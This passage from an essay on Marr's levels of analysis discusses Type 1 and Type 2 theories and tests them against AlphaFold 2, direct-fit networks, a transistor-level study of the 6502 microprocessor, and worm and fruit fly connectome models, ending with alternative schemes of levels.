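Marr found Type 2 problems within vision too. Separating a figure from its background may require many kinds of knowledge about images, which researchers would have to sort out "one by one", improving performance with each addition. Texture is more instructive because a clean theory already existed. Julesz had proposed that people can tell two textures apart at a glance only if they differ in certain simple statistics of brightness, either at single points or between pairs of points. But Julesz later found patterns that differ in their pair statistics but that people can't distinguish. Marr preferred his own untidy collection of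 grouping processes, and warned that a neat theory can often predict performance correctly but explain it wrongly.

He applied the same warning to English grammar. Speakers have to turn ideas that have no linear order into a sequence of words, which listeners turn back into something like the original. The rules of grammar might therefore be conventions for doing this tedious job, with no deep principle behind them. In that case a theory of syntax would be an approximation, as Julesz's was. This is in tension with his view, stated earlier in the same paper, that Chomsky's grammar is a computational theory. By the time of *In Defense of the Approach* he was more optimistic. He accepted that listeners can't analyze syntax entirely apart from meaning, but Mitchell Marcus's successful program for analyzing sentences suggested that they need only a few simple kinds of interaction between the two.

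Finding a Type 1 theory for a problem proves that one exists, but failing to find one does not prove that the problem has only a Type 2 theory, since a better theorist may succeed later. A large program that works may have a simple theory buried under what Marr called a "mound of small administrative decisions". He therefore judged Type 2 results severely, holding that such a program is interesting only if it works, because it may have no other virtue.

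Marr sensibly advised his colleagues to work on problems that probably had Type 1 solutions. He considered stereo vision and edge detection among the problems most likely to have a clean theory, so we can't infer from his successes with them how often the brain's other problems have one.

### How programs came to predict protein structure

Protein folding is a good test of Marr's distinction, partly because the name covers two problems: predicting a protein's final shape from its sequence of amino acids, and explaining how the chain reaches that shape. Christian Anfinsen's 1961 refolding experiment showed that, with important exceptions, the sequence determines the final shape (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021, *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*). The prediction problem therefore has a clear input and output.

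Since the 1990s, researchers have tested their programs in CASP, a contest held every two years to predict unpublished protein structures. Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, report that early methods drew on the physics of folding, but that methods based on statistical knowledge of proteins soon overtook them. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the average score for proteins without a known structure to copy was 52.9 in the twelfth contest and 65.7 in the thirteenth. In the fourteenth, in 2020, Google DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 averaged 85.1.

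AlphaFold 2 learned to predict protein structures from known ones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that it doesn't derive them from a compact symbolic theory of folding. Unlike Levitt and Warshel's method, it doesn't simulate the forces on the chain either. It compares the protein's sequence with those of related proteins. Positions that tend to mutate together are often in contact, because a change at one favors a compensating change at the other. This is a constraint in Marr's sense, so the designers used some theory of the task, even though they left most of the solution to training.

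A program can predict a protein's final shape without modelling how the protein folds into it. Outeiral and colleagues took the series of intermediate structures that eight programs produce on the way to a prediction and compared them with experiments on 170 proteins. Some of these proteins fold in a single step and others pass through an intermediate form. Chain length alone predicted which way a protein folds about 66% of the time, averaged over the two groups. AlphaFold 2, for which they had only one series per protein, was right 61% of the time, and none of the seven other programs did significantly better than chain length. This is good evidence that the programs' steps don't retrace the path of folding, but weaker evidence about what the programs have learned, because nobody designed those steps to imitate a real protein.

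By Marr's standard, AlphaFold 2 is an outstanding Type 2 result because it works, but it doesn't show that protein structure lacks a Type 1 theory. The 2021 essay *Protein folding* describes how Jayanth Banavar and colleagues derived the building blocks of proteins from first principles, without adjustable parameters or reference to particular sequences. Their work falls far short of predicting the shape of a given protein, but it illustrates Marr's point that a related problem may have a simple theory even when every attempt to find one for the original problem has failed.

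### Fitting the data without compact rules

In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue that much of the brain may be more like a network fitted to data than like a Type 1 theory. A cubic millimeter of human cortex contains about 50,000 neurons with around 6,000 adjustable connections each, or about 300 million connections. With that many connections and enough varied experience, a brain could respond well to a new situation by interpolating from similar past cases, without needing to discover the rule that generates them.

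Hasson and colleagues illustrate this with a sine wave. They trained a small artificial network, with about 180,000 adjustable connections, on 10,000 points from the part of the wave between −5 and 5. The network then predicted new points in that range almost perfectly, but its predictions from −15 to −5 and from 5 to 15 bore no relation to the wave. A one-parameter sine formula got every point right. They then changed the data so that the points followed the wave only in the middle and an arbitrary curve on both sides. When trained on the full range, the same network fitted all of it, but the sine formula failed outside the middle. They believe that the world is usually more like the second case.

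On this view, searching for simple rules inside a brain is often a mistake. If experimenters vary one feature of a stimulus and find neurons whose activity varies with it, the result may just reflect the design of their experiment. Hasson and colleagues compare learning to evolution, which produces well-adapted organisms without any understanding of the problems being solved. They propose to understand networks through their architecture, learning rule and objective function, the quantity that learning improves.

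The last item, the objective function, defines success and so brings back part of what Marr wanted. Hasson and colleagues say that a network will generalize only if it has a suitable objective and the world it learns from has structure. Those are facts about the task and the environment, but they amount to less than a computational theory. Marr remarked that "take the opponent's king" defines the goal of chess but hardly describes the problem of playing it. Researchers also have to discover the brain's objective, which they cannot choose as engineers do for an artificial network.

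A blind process can arrive at a solution that has a compact theory. Nobody designed the bird's wing, for example, but aerodynamics explains its shape. The comparison with evolution is therefore less helpful than it looks, because the fact that a brain learns by fitting doesn't show that what it learns has no compact theory.

Hasson and colleagues would call any rule found inside a network an incidental by-product of its data. Recent work on protein networks tests whether such by-products affect the networks' predictions. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, studied three structure predictors and found that in all of them, early layers compute chemical relations between parts of the chain and later layers compute distances. In one network, they altered the internal signals so that two neighboring strands appeared to carry the same electric charge, without changing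 the amino acids. The predicted strands moved about 10 ångströms apart, as like charges should. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) traces a circuit of named concepts in one of the same networks and finds that known biochemistry supports about 73% of the circuit's links.

These results show that a fitted network can be organized in a way that people can describe and that affects its output. They don't refute the direct-fit argument, because the regularities may still come from the training data, and nobody can predict a protein's shape from the summary "chemistry first, then distances". That summary falls somewhere in the middle of Marr's spectrum.

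Hasson and colleagues accept that interpolation may not explain how people reason explicitly, invent mathematics and discover laws that hold far outside their experience. They present direct fit as the starting point from which these abilities must somehow arise.

### Priority without a compact theory

If a system has only a Type 2 theory, the computational level can't be the most important one. Marr wrote that the processes behind texture vision "are all the theory that there is". Research on such a system can also start with only a rough idea of the task. Marr allowed that researchers can learn things from a Type 2 solution beyond the solution itself, because the limits of the machine affect how its processes fit together. He wrote that if syntax is of this type, the important lessons about the nervous system will probably come from details of implementation, which researchers can often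 explore only by building something.

A weaker form of the explanatory reading still holds. Suppose the brain separates figures from backgrounds with fifty rules of thumb that don't follow from any theory. A researcher can still explain what one of the rules contributes by disabling it and measuring how much worse the system becomes at finding figures. The researcher needs a standard of success to do this, but doesn't need to derive the rule from a theory. Protein folding doesn't have even that standard, because there is nothing a folding chain is supposed to compute. Explaining why evolution favored chains that fold reliably wouldn't explain how they fold.

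A compact theory of a problem may also fail to describe the system that solves it. Addition has an excellent Type 1 theory, yet some language models do arithmetic with a collection of partial rules of thumb. We can use the theory to identify the right answers, and therefore the errors that need explaining, but not to work out which rules to look for.

Investigators rarely know in advance which type of problem they have. It is reasonable to look for a compact theory first, since finding one would settle many questions. But failing to find one doesn't show that none exists, so the claim that theory must come first gives investigators no basis for deciding when to stop looking and study the circuit without one.

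## What complete circuit data have and have not revealed

When Marr died in 1980, nobody had a complete wiring diagram of any nervous system, so he couldn't test his claim that such data mean little without a theory of the task. Researchers have since produced connectomes, which are maps of neurons and their connections, for a worm's nervous system and a fruit fly's brain. For comparison, they have also mapped the transistors in a 1970s microprocessor. Whether this work supports Marr's claim depends on how much people had to know about a circuit's job before they could learn anything from its map.

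### A microprocessor treated as a brain

Marr remarked in *The Philosophy and the Approach* that someone who records from single elements of a computer is unlikely to find out what any of them is doing. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried such recordings on a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, of the Atari game console. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the casing of several chips, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and traced 3,510 transistors and their connections. Engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, so the group could turn this map into a simulation that runs video games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, treated the games as three behaviors of an animal, and applied the standard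 methods of neuroscience.

They already knew what a good explanation would look like, because computer science students learn it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, over and over. An instruction might be to add the contents of two registers, which are small stores of one byte each. The arithmetic unit does this with a row of one-bit adders. Each adder takes two binary digits and a carry from the column to the right. Its sum digit is 1 if an odd number of these three inputs are 1, and it carries a 1 to the next column if at least two are. The adders are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

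Jonas and Kording first used an algorithm to sort the transistors around three registers into types according to their connections. Some types made sense, such as one whose members hold stored values in time with the chip's clock. But the chip has only one physical kind of transistor, and the sorting fell far short of explaining how the processor works.

They then disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of another 200 stopped two. Another 186 transistors each stopped only one game. Each of these belongs to a simple component, such as an adder, that isn't specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to call them Donkey Kong transistors or Pitfall transistors. Nearly half of the transistors made no difference.

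Physiologists describe a neuron by its tuning curve, which plots its firing rate against some feature of the stimulus. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors had tuning curves as sharp as many published ones for neurons. None of the five they show has a direct role in setting the pixel's brightness, and their tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

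Four other analyses gave similarly lifelike results:

| Analysis | Result | What engineers know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs look almost independent, but the group as a whole is far from independent. | Very simple interactions produce this pattern. |
| Average activity in each region of the chip | Each region has its own rhythms, with a spectrum like that of brain signals. | The rhythms are by-products of the computation. |
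| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's future activity | The registers influence the accumulator, which holds results. In Pitfall, the accumulator does not influence the registers. | The first finding is right and the second is wrong. |
| Dimensionality reduction, which summarizes the activity of all the transistors in six combined signals | Some signals follow the chip's clock, and one follows its switching between reading and writing memory. | The chip does use both, but they say little about how it processes information. |

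Jonas and Kording could identify the clock only because they compared the six signals with 25 others whose purpose they already knew.

The experiments on single transistors went wrong because they described the task incorrectly. Jonas and Kording asked, as a neuroscientist might, what each transistor contributes to Donkey Kong. But Donkey Kong is a program, and the chip's job is to carry out whatever instruction comes next. They write that better theories "could most obviously have helped", since someone who knew that the processor had adders could have searched for them, for example by looking for a wire that is on exactly when at least two of three other wires are on.

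This supports Marr, though not entirely in the way he wanted. In his scheme, binary digits and carrying belong to the algorithmic level, so someone who knew only that the chip executes instructions wouldn't know to look for a carry. The missing theory was partly about the task and partly about how machines usually perform it.

### Is the chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording list many ways in which a chip differs from a brain, most of which should make the chip easier to understand. Transistors are all alike and fully predictable, whereas neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types and have far more inputs. Brains also compensate for damage.

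In one respect, brains may be easier to study than the 6502 chip. The 6502 uses the same adder for every game, while many neurons have a narrower job. Marr noted that the brain had seemed to be "built along more accommodating lines" than a computer, because physiologists had been able to work out what some single cells do, such as the frog's bug detectors. Jonas and Kording answer that brain areas are only roughly specialized, and that even the primary visual cortex contains very different cells side by side. The chip is probably a poor guide to research on the retina, but a better one for parts of the brain that serve many tasks.

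Another objection is that better experiments would have worked. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the processor did little more than start them. If Jonas and Kording had made it repeat a single arithmetic operation, they would have learned much more from disabling transistors. They grant this, but point out that neuroscientists can rarely find a behavior that engages only one kind of computation. An experimenter would also have to suspect that the chip does arithmetic before writing a program that does nothing else, so the objection relies on part of Marr's point.

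### The worm

In 1986 John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner published the wiring of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent worm about a millimeter long. They had photographed thin slices of worms with an electron microscope and followed every nerve fiber from slice to slice. They found 302 neurons, joined by about 5,000 chemical synapses and about 600 direct electrical connections.

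The map was most useful where the experimenters already knew what the worm was doing. A worm backs away when touched near its head and moves forward when touched near its tail. In 1985 Martin Chalfie and several of the map's makers used the wiring to trace paths from the touch-sensitive cells to the motor neurons, then killed cells along these paths with a laser to see which response disappeared. This worked much better than disabling transistors, partly because the behavior isolates one reflex. The experiment relied on little knowledge of the task, since anyone can see that a worm avoids a touch.

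Later researchers looked for circuits in the worm's wiring without choosing a behavior first. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* describes an analysis that treated the worm's nervous system as a linear system, in which effects add up, and "rediscovered" several known circuits. This is encouraging because the analysis used no information about behavior. But people could recognize the circuits only because earlier experiments had shown what they do.

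The map did not enable anyone to predict the activity of the worm's neurons in general. A wiring diagram leaves out whether a connection excites or inhibits, and how strongly. Suppose neuron A excites neuron C with a strength of 3, and also excites neuron B, which connects to C:

| B's effect on C | Total effect of A on C |
| --- | --- |
| Excites, strength 2 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Inhibits, strength 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
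| Inhibits, strength 4 | 3 − 4 = −1 |

The diagram is the same in all three cases, yet A switches C on in one and off in another. The number of synapses gives some idea of how strong a connection is. Whether B excites or inhibits C depends on the chemical that B releases and on C's receptors for it.

Neurons also release substances that spread beyond the synapse and change how other cells respond, even cells they don't connect to. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) cite recordings from worms in which the anatomical connections poorly predicted how activity spread between cells. They attribute this to signals outside the synapses.

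The worm is weaker evidence for Marr than the chip is, although people often cite it as proof that a connectome explains little. The worm's map lacked facts about the hardware, namely the signs and strengths of the connections and the chemical signals, whereas nothing comparable was missing from the map of the chip. Without those facts, a biologist would have trouble even with an excellent theory of what the worm is doing.

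### How insects see movement

In research on insect vision, by contrast, theories based on behavior came long before anyone had mapped the wiring. In 1956 Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt published experiments on a beetle that turns to follow moving patterns. They held the beetle in place above a lightweight straw globe, which it rotated with its feet as if walking. The straws formed a series of forks, and at each one the beetle chose left or right, so the experimenters could count its turns.

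They changed the brightness at two neighboring points, one after the other. If both points became brighter, or both became darker, the beetle turned in the direction of the sequence. If one became brighter and the other darker, it turned the opposite way. This is the pattern of signs in multiplication, where two positives or two negatives make a positive and a mixed pair makes a negative. Hassenstein and Reichardt proposed a detector that delays the signal from one point, multiplies it by the current signal from the other, and subtracts the same product with the points exchanged:

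response = A(t − τ) × B(t) − A(t) × B(t − τ)

Here A and B are the changes in brightness at the two points, and τ is the delay. Suppose the delay is one time step and a spot passes A at time 0 and B at time 1. At time 1 the first product is 1 × 1 and the second is 0 × 0, so the response is +1. A spot moving the other way gives −1. If A brightens and B then darkens, the response is 1 × (−1) = −1, so the beetle turns the wrong way.

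Reichardt and Poggio later described how a housefly steers toward a target, such as another fly. Marr gives their result in this form:

turning response = D(ψ) + r(ψ) ψ̇

The angle ψ is the target's direction relative to straight ahead, and ψ̇ is the speed at which that angle changes. The term D(ψ) turns the fly toward the target, and r(ψ), which is nearly constant, makes it follow the target's movement. As a made-up example, if D is 2 for each degree and r is 0.5, a target 10 degrees to the right that is moving left at 20 degrees per second produces a response of 20 − 10 = 10. The fly turns right, but only half as strongly as it would for a stationary target, because this one is moving back toward the center.

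The fly's steering responds within 21 milliseconds. Its constants suit chasing another fly a few inches away, so the fly would fail to intercept an elephant a hundred yards off, even though the elephant would look about the right size to chase. Marr concluded that the fly probably has no concept of a surface or an object, just a few triggers and quantities such as ψ and ψ̇. He thought that this system and the one for landing made up about 60% of fly vision.

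Reichardt and Poggio's analysis also gave hints about the circuit. If a detector only added up separate responses to A and B, the total over time would be the same in either order, so detecting direction requires some interaction between two inputs. In his 1976 working paper, Marr reported their suggestion that different neural structures might deal with a target's movement and its position. Early data supported this, since responses to movement seemed to depend mainly on one group of light receptors and responses to position on another, and some mutant fruit flies had trouble only with position.

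Researchers derived the detector and the steering equation from careful measurements of behavior, not from an argument about what an insect ought to compute, and they did not need to look at neurons. Marr had dropped the description of behavior from his top level, but here it served many of the purposes he intended for a computational theory, including guiding physiologists in what to look for.

It took researchers until 2013 to show, using recordings, that two classes of small cells in the fruit fly's visual system, T4 and T5, respond to movement in particular directions. T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones. Each class has four subtypes, one for each of the four main directions.

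### Adding a task to the fly's wiring

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) tested how much wiring and a task can reveal without recordings from neurons. They built a model of the fruit fly's visual system by combining several partial maps and repeating the pattern across the visual field. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The number of synapses in each connection came from the combined map, and data on transmitters and receptors determined whether the connection was excitatory or inhibitory.

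With the wiring map, the model had 734 unknown numbers; without it, there would have been more than a million. Each cell type needed two, one for how fast it reacts and one for its resting voltage, and each pair of connected types needed one for the strength of a single synapse. Lappalainen and colleagues set these numbers by training the model to detect movement in sequences from an animated film. A second network translated the model's activity into a map of movement. It received the activity from only one instant at a time, so it couldn't detect movement by itself.

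They trained 50 such models and compared the ten that performed best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Together, these models correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types prefers light or dark. In the models, as in real flies, T4 and T5 cells were sensitive to the direction of motion, while the cells that feed into them were not.

Two comparisons show what the wiring and the task each contributed. With the full map but random values for the unknown parameters, the model still predicted preferences for light or dark well, but it predicted sensitivity to direction poorly. When it was trained on the task but had only a coarse map of which cell types connect, it predicted neural activity poorly in general. Some facts about this circuit's function can therefore be inferred from its wiring without any theory of the task. An inhibitory connection reverses a preference for light and a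 second one restores it, so the signs of the connections largely determine whether a cell prefers light or dark.

The trained model also suggests how a T4 cell detects the direction of motion. The cell receives fast excitation from the center of its receptive field and delayed inhibition from one side. An edge moving in the preferred direction reaches the excitatory inputs first, so the cell responds before the inhibition takes effect. An edge moving the other way reaches the inhibitory inputs first, and their delayed signal arrives at the same time as the excitation and cancels it.

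Lappalainen and colleagues report that this agrees with voltage recordings, which show weaker responses to movement in the wrong direction but not the boost for movement in the right direction that Hassenstein and Reichardt's multiplication would produce. The T4 cell is closer to a scheme that Barlow and William Levick proposed in 1965 for the rabbit's retina, in which inhibition blocks the response to movement in one direction. The 1956 theory was right that the insect compares neighboring points with unequal delays, but apparently wrong about the arithmetic in this cell. Similarly, Marr and Poggio's account of the problem of stereo vision outlasted their first algorithm for solving it.

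More knowledge of the task went into the model than may be apparent. Lappalainen and colleagues explicitly trained it to detect movement. They also chose cell types from pathways that decades of experiments had linked to movement, and made all cells of a type behave alike across the visual field. They acknowledge that detecting movement is only one of the visual system's functions.

Even so, they supplied much less than Marr asked for. They stated a goal and provided examples, and training found the solution. They did not derive the delayed comparison from facts about the world or explain why a fly needs to see movement. A rough theory of the task was enough to predict what the cells do.

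### Why the right task may still give the wrong circuit

The 50 models did not all find the same solution. For the T4 cells that prefer upward movement in real flies, the models fell into three groups. The cells preferred upward movement in the first group, downward movement in the second, and neither in the third. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The first two groups performed almost equally well, although the light and dark preferences of two inhibitory cell types were swapped between them.

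Lappalainen and colleagues found that models with lower error generally had more realistic cells. But the gap between 5.297 and 5.316 is tiny, and later work suggests it is unreliable. In 2026, *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling* reported that when researchers retrained models of this kind under nominally identical conditions, performance on the task stayed similar, but the group with the lowest error did not reliably match the real cells, and small changes in the score could reorder the groups. A recording from a real T4 cell shows which group is right and which way round the two inhibitory types must be.

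It is also unclear how much of the model's success comes from its wiring. *FlyHack* (2026) compares the model with other families of network, but acknowledges that they differ from it in more than wiring, including how they are trained and whether they contain feedback loops.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied the general problem with pairs of artificial networks. In each pair, a "teacher" network stands in for a brain, and a "student" network is given the teacher's connections but not how each of the teacher's neurons responds to its inputs. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar trained the student to reproduce the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it predicted the activity of the others. Two of the teachers used real wiring, one from a fly larva's movement circuit and the other from the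 adult fly's compass, which tracks the direction the fly is facing.

Given recordings from a small number of neurons, the student predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance. It failed without the connectome. The number of recordings needed depends on how many independent patterns the activity contains, not on the number of neurons. If the activity of 1,000 neurons is always a mixture of three patterns, a few recordings may be enough, and a network of 10,000 neurons with three patterns would need no more.

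In a talk on *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran adds that a connectome often fails to fix a network's activity even when the network performs a specific task. Wiring and a theory of the task may therefore not be enough together. This doesn't contradict the results of Lappalainen and colleagues, who had better information than Beiran's student networks did. Lappalainen and colleagues also ran tests on artificial networks that recognize handwritten digits. Using only the task and a list of which neurons were connected, they predicted activity well when the network had 10% of the possible connections (a median correlation of 0.85), but much less well when it had 80% (0.38). When they also had rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 in both cases. The fly's connections are sparse, and synapse counts give an idea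 of their relative strengths.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's method needs no theory of the task, because a few recordings remove the ambiguity. However, it only predicts activity. Jonas and Kording could predict the state of every transistor perfectly but still did not know what any of the transistors were for.

### A whole brain without training

Shiu and colleagues took another approach and trained nothing. They simulated about 127,000 neurons of the fruit fly's brain, using synapse counts from the connectome and each neuron's probable transmitter. Every neuron follows the same rule:

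T × dv/dt = g − (v − v₀)

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and T is 20 milliseconds. When a connected neuron fires, the input *g* rises or falls by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between them, depending on the transmitter, and then fades within several milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. With these settings, about 160 excitatory synapses must deliver a signal at once to make a resting neuron fire. Shiu and colleagues chose only the 0.275 figure freely and took the others from earlier work.

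In their simulation, Shiu and colleagues first activated the neurons that taste sugar. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, or mouthpart, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Activating the simulated sugar neurons at 100 impulses per second made MN9 fire every time. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations.

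The researchers then tested the model on living flies, using light to activate one cell type at a time. Of 106 cell types, the model predicted that 11 would make MN9 fire, and activating 10 of those made the flies lift the proboscis. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but 4 of them did. The model was therefore right for about 95% of the cell types, but predicting "no effect" for every one would have been right for 87%. Of all 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91% were correct, or 84% without this experiment.

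Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that a little-understood class of taste neurons attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding unless the sugar was very strong, and experiments confirmed this. In the circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly, and recordings confirmed this. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons between the second group and the cell cancel that group's effect, much as neuron B can cancel A's effect on C in the earlier example.

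The model's failures are what one would expect from the worm. Its neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting them has no effect. It therefore missed a cell type that probably promotes feeding by inhibiting an inhibitor. It also missed one that seems to act through neuropeptides, which are among the substances the model leaves out.

Shiu and colleagues present the lack of training as an advantage because their method doesn't require a well-defined task, but they did use knowledge of the task. Earlier experiments had identified which neurons respond to sugar, water and bitter substances, and which motor neuron lifts the proboscis. Shiu and colleagues chose feeding and grooming because biologists already knew where these circuits begin and end. McClamrock thought an investigator needs about this much knowledge. Knowing what the neurons at each end of the circuit do was enough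 for the simulation to find many of the important cells in between.

In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the connections of six little-known cell types in the fly's visual system to work out their receptive fields, and predicted that the cells signal the orientation of lines and edges. He started from the circuit, reversing the order of research that Marr recommended. But he interpreted his results with ideas from earlier research on vision, such as orientation tuning and the completion of illusory contours. Someone who had never heard of Hubel and Wiesel's orientation-tuned cells might have calculated the same receptive fields without seeing what they could be for.

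### A fly's brain that learns to add

Several projects in 2026 use the fly connectome as the design for an artificial network. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses such a network to control a simulated fly's body. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) trains one on tasks further from a fly's life. It preserves which neurons connect to which but lets training set the strength of every connection. The network learns to add numbers, including pairs such as 38 and 45 that require a carry.

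The list of connections is compatible with adding two-digit numbers, which presumably no fly does, so a computation can fit the list and have nothing to do with why the brain has those connections. This is the same underdetermination as in Shagrir's gate, on a much larger scale. An investigator who had only the list could not tell whether a circuit was for feeding or for addition.

Shiu and colleagues' shuffled simulations suggest that the synapse counts rule out much more, but the counts have to be accurate. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports that two reconstructions of the compass circuit can differ about as much as the circuits of two flies do, and that such differences are enough to make trained models of it fail.

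Marr was therefore too pessimistic about circuit data. A simulation built from good data on which neurons connect, how strongly, and whether they excite or inhibit each other can predict which cells a fly needs for feeding. The only theory of feeding this requires is the knowledge that tasting sugar makes a fly extend its proboscis. Marr's view that such data don't show what the neurons' activity represents is better supported. Shiu and colleagues had to use experiments on flies to learn which neurons taste sugar, because nothing in the simulation identifies them.

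## Whether the levels are independent, and how many there are

If the right computation depends on the hardware, nobody can finish a theory of the task before studying the hardware. Marr's priority claim therefore holds only if the levels are fairly independent, though he never said they were completely independent. In 1976 Marr and Poggio called them "nearly independent". *Vision* makes a slightly weaker claim, that they are "coupled, but only loosely" and "not really" independent.

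In both versions, the hardware can influence the algorithm but not the computation, which according to *In Defense of the Approach* is "determined solely by the information-processing task".

### A poor man's theory

The imaginary objector in Marr's dialogue supposes that a process might have two theories. The first is much better but hard to implement in networks of neurons, while the second is a "poor man's version" that neurons can implement very well. The objector asks whether it wouldn't be a waste of effort to develop the first.

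Marr replies that this has probably already happened with shape from shading, the recovery of a surface's shape from its pattern of light and dark. If the light comes from behind the viewer, a matte surface looks brightest when it faces the viewer, and its brightness falls with the cosine of the angle by which it tilts away. A patch at half the maximum brightness is tilted by 60 degrees, but it could tilt in any direction. Berthold Horn found equations that relate shading to shape across a whole surface, and a computer can solve them in simple cases. Marr would not have been surprised if solving them were unreasonably difficult for neurons. People are poor at judging shape from shading, and he suspected that they rely on simple assumptions that are often false. He still thought Horn's work was worthwhile as background for discovering which simplified version people use.

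That is a fair defense of Horn, but Marr concedes more than he admits. If people use the poor man's version, then a computational theory of human vision has to describe that version. They would use it because neurons can compute it easily, not because the task calls for it, since the other theory does the task better. Marr's statement that the task alone determines the computational theory can therefore be true of a theory of the problem, but not of a theory of what a particular animal computes. Bechtel and Shagrir think Marr wanted to describe the function the animal actually computes. They contrast him with Bayesian theorists, who describe the function a system should compute and assume the real system comes close to it.

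### Three levels, four or five

Marr's 1976 scheme had a level for mechanisms, such as adders, multipliers and memories, between the algorithm and the basic components. *Vision* leaves this level out. The choice of algorithm for a Fourier transform depends on the mechanisms available. Someone with adders, multipliers and fast digital memory will use the fast Fourier transform, while someone with a laser and photographic plates will use a parallel optical method.

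Without this level, the methods Jonas and Kording used to study the microprocessor produced plenty of facts about transistors but did not find the adders. Love (2020), in *Levels of biological plausibility*, similarly complains that Marr put all of neuroscience into one level, whereas computer scientists distinguish several layers within the physical machine. This may be partly why some neuroscientists find Marr's scheme inadequate.

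Others have divided the levels differently. Zenon Pylyshyn's 1984 scheme, as McClamrock describes it, has a semantic, a symbolic and a biological level. Semantic explanations refer to things outside the system's state, such as numbers or another person's need for help. In 1982 Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, put a "knowledge level" at the top, where one predicts what an agent will do from its goals and knowledge. Below it he placed the level of symbols and programs, and below that several levels of electronics.

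Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, added learning as a level above computation and evolution as a level above learning. He argued that someone who knows how a system learns to recognize objects can build a machine that recognizes them, even without understanding the algorithm the machine learns.

| Scheme | Levels, from the top down |
| --- | --- |
| Marr and Poggio, 1976 | Computation; algorithm; mechanisms; hardware |
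| *Vision*, 1982 | Computational theory; representation and algorithm; hardware implementation |
| Newell, 1982 | Knowledge; symbols; several levels of electronics |
| Pylyshyn, 1984 | Semantic; symbolic; biological |
| Poggio, 2012 | Evolution; learning and development; computation; algorithms; hardware |

Poggio also gives an example of how learning can help explain why a computation is appropriate. He estimates that a single object can produce more than 100 million distinguishable images as its position, orientation and size vary, while people can probably distinguish no more than a thousand kinds of dog. A system that had to learn each image separately would need an enormous number of examples. If it first removed the effects of position, rotation and size, a single example might be enough. Because examples are scarce, Poggio proposes that removing these effects is the main goal of the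 part of the visual system that recognizes objects.

Poggio printed two colleagues' objections alongside his proposed revision. Keith Nishihara suggested that learning has a computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms of its own, so it belongs in a separate column next to vision. Joel Leibo asked whether evolution is anything more than one particular learning algorithm, and did not see how anyone could completely describe a complex system at the "learning" level. Poggio accepted that the revision was partly a matter of taste.

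Nishihara's arrangement is better. Marr's levels correspond to questions about a process, and we can ask the same questions about learning, which is another process. Nishihara's arrangement can also include Poggio's example, in which a fact about how the system learns is a reason the visual system computes what it does.

### A change of grain and a change of context

McClamrock thinks that people who count levels this way confuse two kinds of change in description. A change of grain breaks an activity into smaller steps. A change of context keeps the parts the same size but describes them by their role in the larger system. Machine language and assembly language differ only in context. A program in machine language is a string of numbers. Assembly language replaces each number with a label for what it does at that point, without breaking it into smaller parts. The same number may be a command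 in one place and a quantity to add in another, so its label can differ.

Marr's step from the computation to the algorithm changes both the grain and the context of the description. In his cash register example, addition becomes a series of operations on columns, which is the change of grain, and the description switches from numbers to the digits that stand for them, which is the change of context.

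If the scheme meant that a brain has exactly three levels of grain, McClamrock says, it would be making a substantial empirical claim that is probably false. He proposes instead that a system may have any number of such levels, and that one can take Marr's three perspectives on each of them. The microprocessor's arithmetic circuits are a good illustration:

| Part | What it contributes | How it does so | What carries out the steps |
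| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic unit | Adds two bytes when an instruction calls for it | Works column by column, with carrying | One-bit adders |
| One-bit adder | Supplies one digit of the sum and the carry for the next column | Combines three binary digits by logical rules | Logic gates |
| Logic gate of the type called NOR | Supplies an intermediate result to the adder | Gives 1 only if both inputs are 0 | Transistors |

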